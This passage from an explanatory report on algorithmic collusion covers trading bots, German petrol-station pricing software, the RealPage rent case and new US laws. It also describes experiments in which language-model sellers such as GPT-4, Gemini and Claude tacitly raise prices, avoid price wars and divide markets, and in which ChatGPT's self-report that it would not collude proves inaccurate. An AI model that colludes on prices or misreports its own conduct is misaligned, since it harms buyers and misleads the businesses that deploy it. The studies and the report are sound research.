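Good luck has no such lasting effect. If the noise traders had sold 600 units, the price would have been 102, A would have earned 4,000, and its estimate would have risen to 1,840. A would have kept ordering 400, and later results would have brought the estimate back towards 1,600. The bot corrects its overestimates because it keeps placing those orders, but its underestimates persist because it stops placing the orders that would correct them.

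Small orders have unlucky rounds too, and one of those could send A back to 400. But the same surprise costs an order of 300 a quarter less than an order of 400, so the large order is more likely to end up with a bad estimate. The switch also becomes harder to reverse once bot B has had similar luck. With both at 300, A earns 1,800 on average, and another surprise purchase of 600 units would lower that estimate only to 1,620. An order of 400 would now earn A 2,000 on average, but its table still puts the figure at 1,360. (In the simulations the weight on new results is 0.01, so it takes a run of bad rounds to put a bot off.)

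Dou and colleagues confirmed that the bots did not rely on threats. When they forced one bot in the noisy market to trade more, it made money at the other's expense, and the other did not change how it traded. Better software could therefore exploit these bots, as it did some of the pricing programs. Dou and colleagues call this route to collusion "artificial stupidity", a phrase the press took up. In *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, Rogelberg (2025) quotes Dou's explanation that the bots "just believed sub-optimal trading behavior as optimal".

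Whether this counts as collusion is disputed, as it is for pricing programs that learn poorly. Dou and colleagues require only that the traders earn more than they would under competition and that each could gain in the short run by breaking the pattern, at a cost to the others. They accept that the learning bias might not count under the definition of Calvano and colleagues, which requires reward and punishment. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, rejects the word for both routes, arguing that collusion means a secret agreement and that Dou and colleagues themselves say there was none. That is a fair objection about ordinary usage, but economists have long studied tacit collusion, and the label doesn't change how much people lose by trading against the bots.

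### Conditions and costs

The two routes respond differently to changes in the market:

| Change | Punishment through the price | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| More random orders | Weaker | Stronger |
| More bots | Weaker, from four bots upwards | Weaker |
| Bots give more weight to the future | Stronger | Hardly any change |
| Few information-insensitive investors | Does not arise | Still arises |

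Without many of the investors in the last row, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives. Informed traders then have to hide their orders among the random ones to keep the price from revealing what they know. This makes the price too noisy for punishment to work, even when the random orders are small.

The profit-gain index dips at intermediate noise levels because there is too much noise for collusion through punishment and too little for collusion through learning bias. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) describes the bots as colluding at both ends of the range "but not in the middle". Simple remedies are risky because the two kinds of collusion have different causes. Limiting the bots' memory might prevent punishment, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could also worsen the learning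 bias.

The bots' profits were only about 10 per cent above the competitive level, even though an index of 0.75 suggests a nearly complete cartel. Two informed traders have little to gain from colluding in this market. In the example, even a perfect cartel raises each bot's profit by only 12.5 per cent, from 1,600 to 1,800. An index of 0.75 corresponds to orders of 350 each and a profit of 1,750.

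The price is then 107, 5 below the asset's value, compared with 4 below under competition. So the bots gain modestly, while the price error grows by a quarter. The larger error matters to people outside the market to the extent that they use the price to judge what the asset is worth.

In the low-noise market, each bot earned about 54 a round, and the information-insensitive investors lost the combined 108. Only about 10 of that came from the bots colluding by holding back. The rest would have been lost without collusion, because competing bots would still have known more than the people they traded with. With more noise, each bot again earned about 54, but 88 of the combined 108 came from the information-insensitive investors and 20 from the noise traders. In an extreme case, the noise traders lost about 125 a round, and the information-insensitive investors shared in the winnings, gaining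 about 16.

Dou and colleagues also report lower liquidity, which they measure by how little of a random order ends up in the market maker's inventory. By the model's formulas, a full cartel of two in the low-noise market would double that share. But the share is below a millionth with or without the cartel, because the information-insensitive investors absorb almost everything. At least in this setting, the loss of price accuracy seems more serious than the loss of liquidity.

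### Bots that plan ahead

Both routes lead bots to trade too little. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, October 2026) describes newer work by the same three researchers in which bots learned to trade too much and then reverse. These bots are Q-learners with an added planning component that helps them anticipate how today's trades will change the market they face later.

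The simulated market also differs in that it includes trend followers, who buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen, and limits the traders who would normally bet against a mispriced asset. Suppose the asset's value rises from 100 to 112. The bots buy together, the rising price attracts the trend followers, and the price overshoots to, say, 120. The bots then sell to the trend followers at well above 112, and the price falls back. They can do the reverse after bad news.

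This is harder to coordinate than small orders are. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) identifies two obstacles. Once the price has reached 120, each bot has an incentive to sell before the others, so a pattern of selling together tends to break down just when it is worth most. And if a bot spoils the bubble before it has grown large, the others can do little to punish it. In the simulations, bots overcame both obstacles with a more elaborate form of punishment through the price, again without exchanging messages. They converged on this behaviour when trend-following was strong.

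In the first study the price responds too weakly to news, whereas here it responds too strongly and then reverses. Goldstein thinks this overreaction is the greater worry for regulators responsible for stability, because it makes prices more volatile. Testing only for traders holding back would not detect it.

### From the simulation to real markets

None of these results shows that trading bots collude in real markets. Dou and colleagues point out that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, and that leading hedge funds are adopting AI for trading. This is evidence that firms use such methods, but it does not show what happens when their programs interact. Goldstein says that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so market records cannot yet show whether the bots collude.

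He nevertheless considers the simulations quite credible as a guide to real markets, because algorithms, unlike human volunteers, have no awareness of being in a laboratory. This addresses only one reason an experiment might mislead. A bot that behaves identically in the simulation and the real market can still get different results if the real market has different rules, different competitors or changing conditions.

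Training time is another obstacle. The bots needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, and each round covers the whole life of an asset. A firm would have to train them in a simulator, which Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. Bots from different firms would then trade against bots they had not trained with. When Calvano and colleagues separated pricing programs from their training partners, the programs lost most of their collusive profit. The learning bias may persist better under these conditions, since a bot that avoids large orders does so regardless of which bots it trades against.

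The choice of algorithm could matter as much. *Ex Machina*, a separate simulation study, had AI agents decide when to withdraw money from a mutual fund. Q-learners coordinated with each other but tended to withdraw too early, which made the fund more fragile. Language models behaved more closely to what economic theory predicts, but they differed more in their beliefs and coordinated less well. A market full of language-model traders might therefore go wrong in ways that experiments with Q-learners do not reveal.

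## Petrol stations, apartment rents and the law on algorithmic pricing

Market records do not show which share traders use which algorithms, so economists have looked for collusion in markets where prices are easier to observe. Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government unit, which passes it on to apps and websites for drivers. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues used these records to infer which stations had switched to pricing software and how their profit margins then changed. Margins rose only at stations with competitors, and in markets with two or three stations, only when every station had switched. American lawsuits over apartment rents concern a different arrangement, in which competing landlords took advice from the same company, RealPage. Competition law can deal with a shared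 adviser much more easily than with separate programs that learn to match each other.

### Inferring which stations used software

Trade publications suggest that AI pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record shows who bought it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the study's authors, explains how the team inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. The team measured how many times a day each station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil prices and to the local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week of the sharpest change. If the weeks for at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 per cent of stations qualified.

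Every station has some week when each habit changes most sharply, so a few will have two of these weeks close together by chance. Reassuringly, most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading. Still, the results depend on how the researchers label stations. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three habits instead of four, counted about 30 per cent of stations as adopters, and estimated that software raised margins by 9 per cent. With four habits, the estimate is about 15 per cent.

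### What happened to margins

A station's margin is the difference between its retail price and the wholesale price. Comparing adopters' margins with other stations' would be misleading, because managers who buy pricing software may also be better at the job in other ways. The researchers therefore used instrumental variables. They took the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign that headquarters was supporting the software, perhaps with subsidies, and estimated the effect of adoption using only the differences in adoption that this support could explain. This works if headquarters did not change anything else that affected margins at the same time. As a check, the 2021 draft instead used local broadband quality, which matters because the software needs a good connection. The resulting estimates were similar but somewhat larger.

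The strongest evidence comes from comparing markets. Stations that were alone in their postcode saw no significant gain from the software, though they should have gained if it raised margins simply by forecasting demand better. Where only one of two stations adopted it, average margins did not change either. But where every station in a market of two or three adopted it, margins were almost 40 per cent higher than where none did, according to Clark and Ershov. In the 2021 draft, a 38 per cent increase in two-station markets came to 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

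The exact size of the effect is uncertain. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a notice for a talk by Ershov, gives 30 per cent for markets where everyone adopted. The Competition Law Association's *When Codes Collude* reports that an economist at a British panel in June 2026 cited a top figure of 28 per cent.

In markets where all stations had adopted algorithmic pricing, stations became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but not more likely to follow a price increase. This could keep prices high, as the two-seller market illustrates. A seller that cuts its price from 15 to 14 normally takes all hundred buyers and earns 400. If its rival matches the cut at once, the two still split the buyers and the seller earns 200, less than the 250 it earned before, so even a seller that cares nothing about the future has no reason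 to cut.

Part of this finding follows from the method, because the researchers used fast responses to competitors as one of the signs of adoption. The method doesn't explain why the stations responded faster only to price cuts. A bigger problem would arise if a station without software changed its habits because its neighbour had adopted it, since the method could then count both as adopters.

### A year before margins rose

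In the 2021 draft, margins did not start to rise until about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing programs. Better forecasting should have raised margins sooner, so the researchers took the delay as a sign that the programs were learning not to undercut each other.

However, a year is surprisingly short compared with the simulations. Frick notes that the German stations changed prices about once an hour on average, which gives fewer than 9,000 rounds in a year. Even the faster programs that Frick tested needed more than five times as many rounds to learn punishments. Frick suggests that this mismatch may weaken either the German evidence or the case for using the simulations as a guide to real markets.

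Commercial programs may have a head start, because developers first train them on past prices and sales. But a program can't learn from records of prices set by people how another program will respond, so the stations may have arrived at high prices in a simpler way, such as by matching every price cut. Managers might also have come to trust the software only gradually, although developers say most customers let it run unattended. The draft's data end in December 2018, so a market that switched in mid-2017 would show only about six months of higher margins.

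The records also do not show whose software a station used. Harrington (2024) points out that German stations widely adopted a product from one company, a2i Systems. If two competing stations both used it, their prices might have risen because they took pricing advice from the same company, rather than because two separate programs had learned to match each other. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of petrol-pricing software to find out. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software companies or petrol brands.

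### RealPage as a shared adviser

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords every day. The US government's complaint, quoted by the news site Common Dreams, alleges that competing landlords agreed to share nonpublic information about their rents and other lease terms, which RealPage used to train and run the software. The Justice Department also alleged that the software limited rent decreases and aligned competitors' prices, and that RealPage hosted meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information.

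Private data matter because a landlord can advertise one rent and quietly agree a lower one. If competitors find out late, they respond late, and the landlord benefits from the extra tenants for longer. An adviser that sees every client's leases can remove that delay, which makes high rents easier to sustain.

A shared adviser can recommend high rents to all its clients at once, while independent programs have to find a high price by trial and error. It also leaves investigators contracts, data feeds and meeting notes, whereas separate programs may leave only their code and a history of prices.

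Competitors can also share data without sharing price recommendations. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes a study of seven years of petrol prices in Melbourne, where the largest retailers used a private data platform to coordinate prices. Market margins rose by about 30 per cent over the period.

The US government and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025. According to Associated Press' *New limits for a rent algorithm that prosecutors say let landlords drive* (2025), the company would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. It agreed to the following changes:

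- The software may not use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- The models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state, so they cannot learn from this data what is special about one city.
- RealPage must remove or redesign the features that limited price decreases or aligned competitors' prices.
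- It must stop surveying the market for sensitive information, and it may not discuss nonpublic data or pricing strategies at its meetings about the software.
- It must accept a court-appointed monitor and help the government's case against property companies that used the software.

Landlords can still use software that works from public data. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns for stronger antitrust enforcement, called the settlement a sham because "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". In spring 2026 the government maintained that the deal fully resolved the problem (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). That July the Justice Department (2026) filed a further proposed judgment, which specifies that data do not count as nonpublic merely because they require a paid subscription. Landlords can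 therefore use a wider range of data than the word "public" suggests.

Renters had brought their own case. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court had approved settlements worth nearly $360 million by early November 2026. According to the claimants' website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the settling defendants deny wrongdoing and the court had not decided who was right. Both sides wanted to avoid the risk and cost of a trial, so the sum is weak evidence of how much the software raised rents.

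### Why the law looks for an agreement

The main US ban on collusion, in the Sherman Act of 1890, covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The EU and UK bans also cover "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement. Under all these laws, a company may watch its competitors' public prices and respond to them.

One reason the law requires an agreement is that high prices are poor evidence of collusion, since costs or demand may have risen. Another is that a court would struggle to say what the sellers should do instead. Suppose both sellers in the two-seller market charge 15, and each knows that the other would match a cut. If a court banned matching, a seller whose rival cut its price would lose every buyer. If the court ordered both sellers to charge 11, it would have to work out the right price and revise it whenever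 costs changed.

A further reason, according to Clark and Ershov, is that human colluders keep their pricing rules in their heads, so authorities look for communication between them. They conclude that in most countries a company breaks no law by independently adopting pricing software, even if prices rise as a result.

These laws apply more easily to a shared adviser because each client has a contract with it. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the adviser as the hub and its clients as the spokes. But a landlord's contract with RealPage is not an agreement with other landlords, so plaintiffs still have to show some common understanding among the landlords to prove that they fixed prices together. Lawmakers in California and New York have tried to make this easier for plaintiffs.

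### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *AB 325* in October 2025, and it took effect in 2026. The law applies to every industry and bans people from using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a contract or conspiracy to restrain trade. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* quotes the definition, which covers any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term. The data can be public or private. The law also bans anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm from coercing others to adopt its recommended prices.

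Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025) observes that a violation of the California law still requires a conspiracy or coercion, so the law may cover little that was not already illegal. Lawmakers first sought a stronger measure, a ban on pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, but dropped the idea, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025).

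The change to court procedure may matter more. In federal court, plaintiffs generally have to allege facts that exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently, which is hard before they have seen any internal documents. In California they now need only allege facts that make an agreement plausible, so more cases should get far enough for plaintiffs to examine the software.

New York's law is narrower but goes further. Under Section 340-b of the state's General Business Law, certain uses of rent-setting software count as "an unlawful agreement" if a landlord acts knowingly or with reckless disregard (Rosen, *Algorithmic Pricing*, 2025). Plaintiffs may therefore not have to prove that the landlords reached an understanding. The law, which took effect on 15 December 2025, also bans anyone from facilitating an agreement not to compete by licensing software that performs a "coordinating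 function" (HSF Kramer, *New York's prohibition on algorithmic rental pricing programs goes into effect*, 2025). Philadelphia and several other cities have their own bans.

Neither law would do much about two German petrol stations whose separate programs had learned to match each other's prices. New York's law covers only housing, and California's does not apply to separate programs. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes an assurance that the California law does not affect businesses that use their own proprietary tools. If both stations used the same company's product, California's definition would cover it, but someone would still have to show conspiracy or coercion.

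### Enforcement in 2026

Elsewhere, authorities mostly apply existing law to pricing software. In a 2024 case about hotel prices, the FTC and the Justice Department told the court that companies cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust law. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) want the agencies to extend their guidance to the instructions companies give language models.

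JD Supra's *Global Cartel Fines Surge To Highest Level Since 2021* reports that the European Commission has confirmed it is conducting several inquiries into algorithmic pricing but has not released details. Polish authorities are investigating banks and drug wholesalers. According to the review, very few cases have been publicly announced worldwide, and a common position is that using software does not excuse an underlying agreement or concerted practice. That position does not settle how the law treats cases where neither exists.

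Official advisers in Germany and the UK have considered going further. In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission suggested that, if evidence of algorithmic collusion emerged, companies caught in prohibited conduct might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it. It also raised the possibility of regulating the software's suppliers. A British expert panel wrote in 2019 that evidence of algorithms colluding by themselves might require a new legal approach. The German petrol study is the kind of evidence both had in mind, but the UK, like the EU, still relies on its general ban on agreements and concerted practices.

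### Should high prices be enough?

Clark and Ershov think software weakens the old argument for looking only at communication between companies, because pricing rules are now in code instead of in people's heads. Authorities could identify rules that make collusion more likely and tell companies to avoid them. This would work best for rules that a programmer wrote. A program that learned by trial and error may contain only a large table of numbers, with no written rule to ban.

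*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), a law review article, argues that pricing algorithms can harm consumers even when companies do not collude, so antitrust law cannot solve the problem. It proposes that governments directly regulate when and how companies set prices. One such rule would limit how often sellers may change their prices. This would slow down retaliation, and nobody would have to prove an agreement or decide what a fair price is, but sellers would also be slower to pass on lower costs.

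Others fear that broader liability would punish ordinary business. A station manager who looks across the road and matches a competitor's price does what the German software did, only more slowly. Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in Germany in 2015, before the software became widespread. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours free markets, argues that pricing algorithms help companies find the right price faster. PYMNTS's *Between Efficiency and Illegality* says that software can also raise prices lawfully, for instance by charging more to customers willing to pay more.

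*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* reports an experiment in which people could choose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. Between 45 and 86 per cent did so, depending on the stage and version, but there was only limited evidence that this encouraged collusion. Simulations that give every seller an algorithm may therefore overstate the risk. However, the German stations also chose whether to use algorithms, and their margins rose where all of them did.

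That result is enough to justify investigating a market, but not to find any particular pair of stations guilty, because it is an average over stations that the researchers only inferred were using software. A rule based on outcomes would need much better evidence about individual sellers, which is one reason people are interested in statistical audits of pricing software.

Restricting data, as the RealPage settlement does, avoids having to judge prices, but it can backfire if it affects only some competitors. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) studied a petrol market where competition weakened after an antitrust settlement in which one company lost access to detailed, rapidly updated data on its rivals' prices. A company that cannot see its rivals' price changes cannot respond quickly, so its rivals can count on its price staying the same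 and have less reason to cut their own.

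## Language models that set prices without talking to each other

A shop owner can describe the business to a language model in a few sentences and ask for a price, without the hundreds of thousands of rounds of training that a Q-learner needs. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran the first pricing experiment of this kind. Two sellers run by language models charged well above the competitive price within 300 rounds, although they could not exchange messages. Later experiments found the same with some models but not others, and their results conflict on whether collusion survives when competing sellers use different models or instructions.

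### Two sellers, two wordings

The sellers competed in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.925. GPT-4 set each seller's price in a separate call. Each prompt included the seller's cost, a price above which nobody would buy, and, for the last 100 rounds, both sellers' prices and that seller's own sales and profit. It did not include the demand formula or the fact that the rival was a computer program.

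GPT-4 has no memory between calls, so in each round it also wrote notes on its plans and insights, which it received in the next round. A GPT-4 seller with no competitors found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after every round.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the model to explore different prices, and neither mentioned cooperation or retaliation. The first also told the model not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and reminded the model that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

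The researchers ran each version 21 times. Prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds under the second wording, and the profit-gain index was about 0.55. Prices were substantially higher under the first wording, in some runs above the monopoly price, and the sellers' combined profit came close to the monopoly level. When the researchers asked whether undercutting a competitor sells more, GPT-4 answered yes 20 times out of 20 under either wording, so the reminder in the second wording added no new information and probably just drew the model's attention to undercutting.

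The same thing happened in auctions where two models bid for an item worth the same to both. Bidders told in their instructions that lower bids mean higher profits made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, while those told that higher bids win more often made 0.6 per cent. A business owner could easily write either instruction without thinking about collusion. Asking the model whether it would collude wouldn't help much, since ChatGPT told the researchers it would not lead them to collude with other sellers.

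In February 2026 the researchers repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first wording. The average price was 1.79, but the profit-gain index was only about 0.43. Two sellers who both charged 1.79 in every run would have reached 0.89, so in some runs the prices must have been far apart or above the monopoly price.

### Expecting a price war

The notes give some idea of why GPT-4 kept its prices up. Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. About 60 per cent of these came from sellers with the first wording.

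A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the researchers tested whether such sentences affect prices. They rewound the runs to an early round, replaced one seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and let it set a price. Across 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. When they used sentences about undercutting instead, also erasing the insights, the price fell by 0.038, so the erasure cannot explain the rise. The sentence about price wars raised prices less for sellers with the first wording (0.020) than for those with the second (0.058), perhaps because the first group was already avoiding price wars without writing about them.

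The price wars themselves were mild. Fish and colleagues estimated how sellers responded to each other's ordinary price changes. When a rival charged 10 cents less, a seller with the first wording charged only about 1 cent less in the next round, and the effect then faded. A seller that cut its price by 10 cents from the monopoly level for one round would gain about 0.043 in profit, then lose about 0.01 in total from a response of the estimated size. A response that weak would not deter anyone who knew about it. A larger cut might provoke a stronger reaction than this average suggests, but the sellers seem to have held back mostly because they *expected* a price war.

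How often a model mentions price wars is also a poor guide to whether it colludes, since a seller may mention them because it is in one. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets with cheap models from four companies. DeepSeek's model mentioned price wars in 53 per cent of its notes and Claude in 4 per cent, yet markets made up entirely of Claude sellers were far more collusive.

### Dividing up products

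Sellers can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. Lin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 choose quantities in a Cournot market with two sellers and two products. Each seller could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. According to Lee, each seller withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply, again without exchanging messages. *Institutional AI* (2026), which aims to replicate this market, notes that the sellers had persistent memory.

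Suppose two sellers offer the same two products, and each has a cost advantage in one of them. Each product's price is 120 minus the total quantity sold, and a unit costs 30 for the seller with the advantage and 60 for the other. When they compete, the low-cost seller of each product makes 40 units and the high-cost seller makes 10. The price is 70, and they earn 1,600 and 100 on that product, so each seller earns 1,700 across both. If each drops its weaker product, it makes 45 units of the other, sells them at 75, and earns 2,025. Each seller gives up 100 on the product it drops and gains 425 on the one it keeps, while buyers pay 5 more per unit of either product.

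Specialisation alone is therefore weak evidence of collusion, since the low-cost seller makes most of the units even under competition. Stronger evidence is a seller giving up sales that would still be profitable. In the example, a seller that went back to making 7 units of its weaker product would earn an extra 56 if the other did not retaliate.

### Patience

If threats of retaliation keep prices high, sellers who care little about future profit should compete. Fish and colleagues tested this by rewriting the second wording to say that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". The average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. This does not contradict the theory, because the instruction did not specify a discount rate and even a discount factor of about 0.4 is enough to sustain collusion in this market.

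Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, to set prices in the same market. Each seller's instructions stated a discount factor of 0.95 or 0. The researchers ran each combination ten times, stopping a run once the two prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds.

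Two patient sellers settled at an average price of 1.80, and two impatient ones at 1.47, the competitive price. With one of each, the average was 1.62, almost exactly halfway between the two. Prices are lower in the mixed market than with two patient sellers because one seller is impatient, and there is no evidence in these averages that the difference between the sellers lowers prices further. Keppo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that diversity in the sellers' time horizons itself disrupts coordination.

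They repeated the test with GPT-5-mini, running each combination five times. Two impatient sellers charged about 1.05, barely above their cost of 1, and each earned about a tenth of the competitive profit. Either could have more than tripled its profit in the same round by charging 1.33, so the model was not maximising immediate profit. Patient sellers told to avoid collusion charged about the same, 1.04.

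Two patient GPT-5-mini sellers without that instruction charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. With one patient and one impatient seller, the average price fell to 2.00. Keppo and colleagues count this as weaker collusion, but the demand formula suggests that, measured by profit, the mixed pair was much closer to a successful cartel than the patient pair. The profit-gain index is about 0.96 if both sellers charge 2.00 and only about 0.14 if both charge 2.31, because so many buyers stay away at the higher price.

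### What each seller can see

Keppo and colleagues also hid one seller's past prices from the other. When both sellers were patient, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58. In the run they describe in detail, the uninformed seller settled at 1.60. The informed seller tried charging more, got no response, and then undercut its rival at 1.55, as the theory of retaliation predicts.

Bichler and colleagues kept the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, and changed how the sellers used it. In one setup, which closely copied the original experiment, the model set a price every round after reading a list of the last 100 rounds, including the rival's prices. In the other, the model decided only every 25 or 50 rounds. It read a summary of how each price had performed for its own seller, without the rival's prices, and assigned a probability to each of 21 possible prices. Software then drew the seller's prices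 from those probabilities.

In a market where the cheaper seller wins every customer, two sellers with the first setup kept prices high, and buyers received 15 per cent of the total gains from trade. With the second setup, prices fell close to the competitive level and buyers received 95 per cent. The sellers that decided every 50 rounds had the same profit-focused wording in their instructions as those with the first setup, so the wording doesn't explain the difference.

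To find out which change mattered, the researchers returned to the market where products differed slightly and changed one part of the first setup at a time, running each version five times. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the gap between the actual and competitive prices, as did replacing the list of rounds with a summary. Under the full second setup, prices rose only 13 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

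The model discussed the rival's behaviour in 96 to 99 per cent of its notes when it saw raw histories with the rival's prices, but in 3 to 6 per cent when it saw summaries without those prices.

In one run, a model competed against a very simple program that raised its price one step after any round with a sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. The model quickly responded to what it saw, charging exactly the same price as the program from round 3 on. Customers were split between sellers with the same price, so the program always made a sale and kept raising its price. By round 21, both were charging the highest price that buyers would pay.

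### More sellers, from different companies

Theory predicts that collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows. Keppo and colleagues report that groups of three, four and five patient sellers charged 36, 11 and 3 per cent more than the competitive price. However, they measured all three groups against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The same demand formula gives competitive prices of about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. The groups' average prices of 2.00, 1.63 and 1.51 were therefore 46, 23 and 15 per cent above the competitive price.

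Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for a market of that size. Four sellers priced about as far above the competitive level as two did, although their profit-gain index was lower (roughly 0.57, compared with 0.91 for two sellers). With five sellers, prices never settled, and the figure of 1.51 is the lowest of the five prices in the last round. Extra sellers weaken collusion here, but more slowly than the reported percentages suggest.

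Lee used four sellers in order to mix models. The models were the cheapest that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek offered, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. All received a shortened version of the first wording from the original experiment. Lee tried eleven combinations and ran each one 20 times, for 200 rounds per run. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

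| Sellers | Average price | Profit-gain index | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
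| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

In 14 of the 20 runs with four GPT sellers, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that many buyers bought nothing. The negative index for these sellers is therefore not a sign of competition. Their notes mostly contained rules for staying close to the other sellers' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices from settling in almost any market.

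Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and then almost stopped changing them. The exceptions were four all-Gemini runs in which prices never fell and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the sellers called this a stable, cooperative equilibrium.

Lee argues that Gemini raises prices in mixed markets because it starts and stops at the highest prices. This is plausible, and runs in which Gemini had to open at 2.00 would test it. But the evidence for any single mixture is weak. In Lee's main test, none of the seven differences between a mixed market and the average of its same-model markets is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the difference for Gemini with GPT changed direction between the two days of data collection. The result for one seller of each model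 is the most reliable, because the index was lower than the same-model average by nearly the same amount on both days.

### A price leader and its followers

In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. Each seller's sales follow the demand formula from the Q-learning experiments, with four price terms in the denominator instead of two.

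The term is e^((2 − 1.85)/0.25) = 1.82 for a Gemini seller and e^((2 − 1.79)/0.25) = 2.32 for a DeepSeek seller, so the bottom of the fraction is 2 × 1.82 + 2 × 2.32 + 1 = 9.28. Out of 1,000 potential buyers, each Gemini seller gets 196, each DeepSeek seller gets 250, and 108 buy nothing. Each unit costs the seller 1, so a Gemini seller earns 0.85 × 196 = 167 and a DeepSeek seller earns 0.79 × 250 = 197.

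| Prices | Gemini seller earns | DeepSeek seller earns |
|---|---|---|
| All at 1.85 | 187 | 187 |
| Gemini at 1.85, DeepSeek at 1.79 | 167 | 197 |
| All at 1.79 | 178 | 178 |
| All at the competitive price | 81 | 81 |

The leaders each lost 20 because the followers charged 6 cents less. They could have recovered about half of this by matching the lower price, but they mostly did not. After round 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time. Leading was still worthwhile, because the leaders earned about twice what they would have under competition.

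The followers also held back. A DeepSeek seller that cut its price to about 1.51 while the others kept theirs unchanged would have earned nearly 260 in that round. Instead, it settled for a small advantage that the leaders tolerated.

Lee found that when two models shared a market, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee says the same order appears when all four compete, but Claude's index in that market was higher than DeepSeek's (0.16 versus 0.12). The broader finding that the model that did most to raise prices was not the one that gained most is better supported than the exact ranking. A regulator that targets the most profitable seller could therefore miss the one that set the high price.

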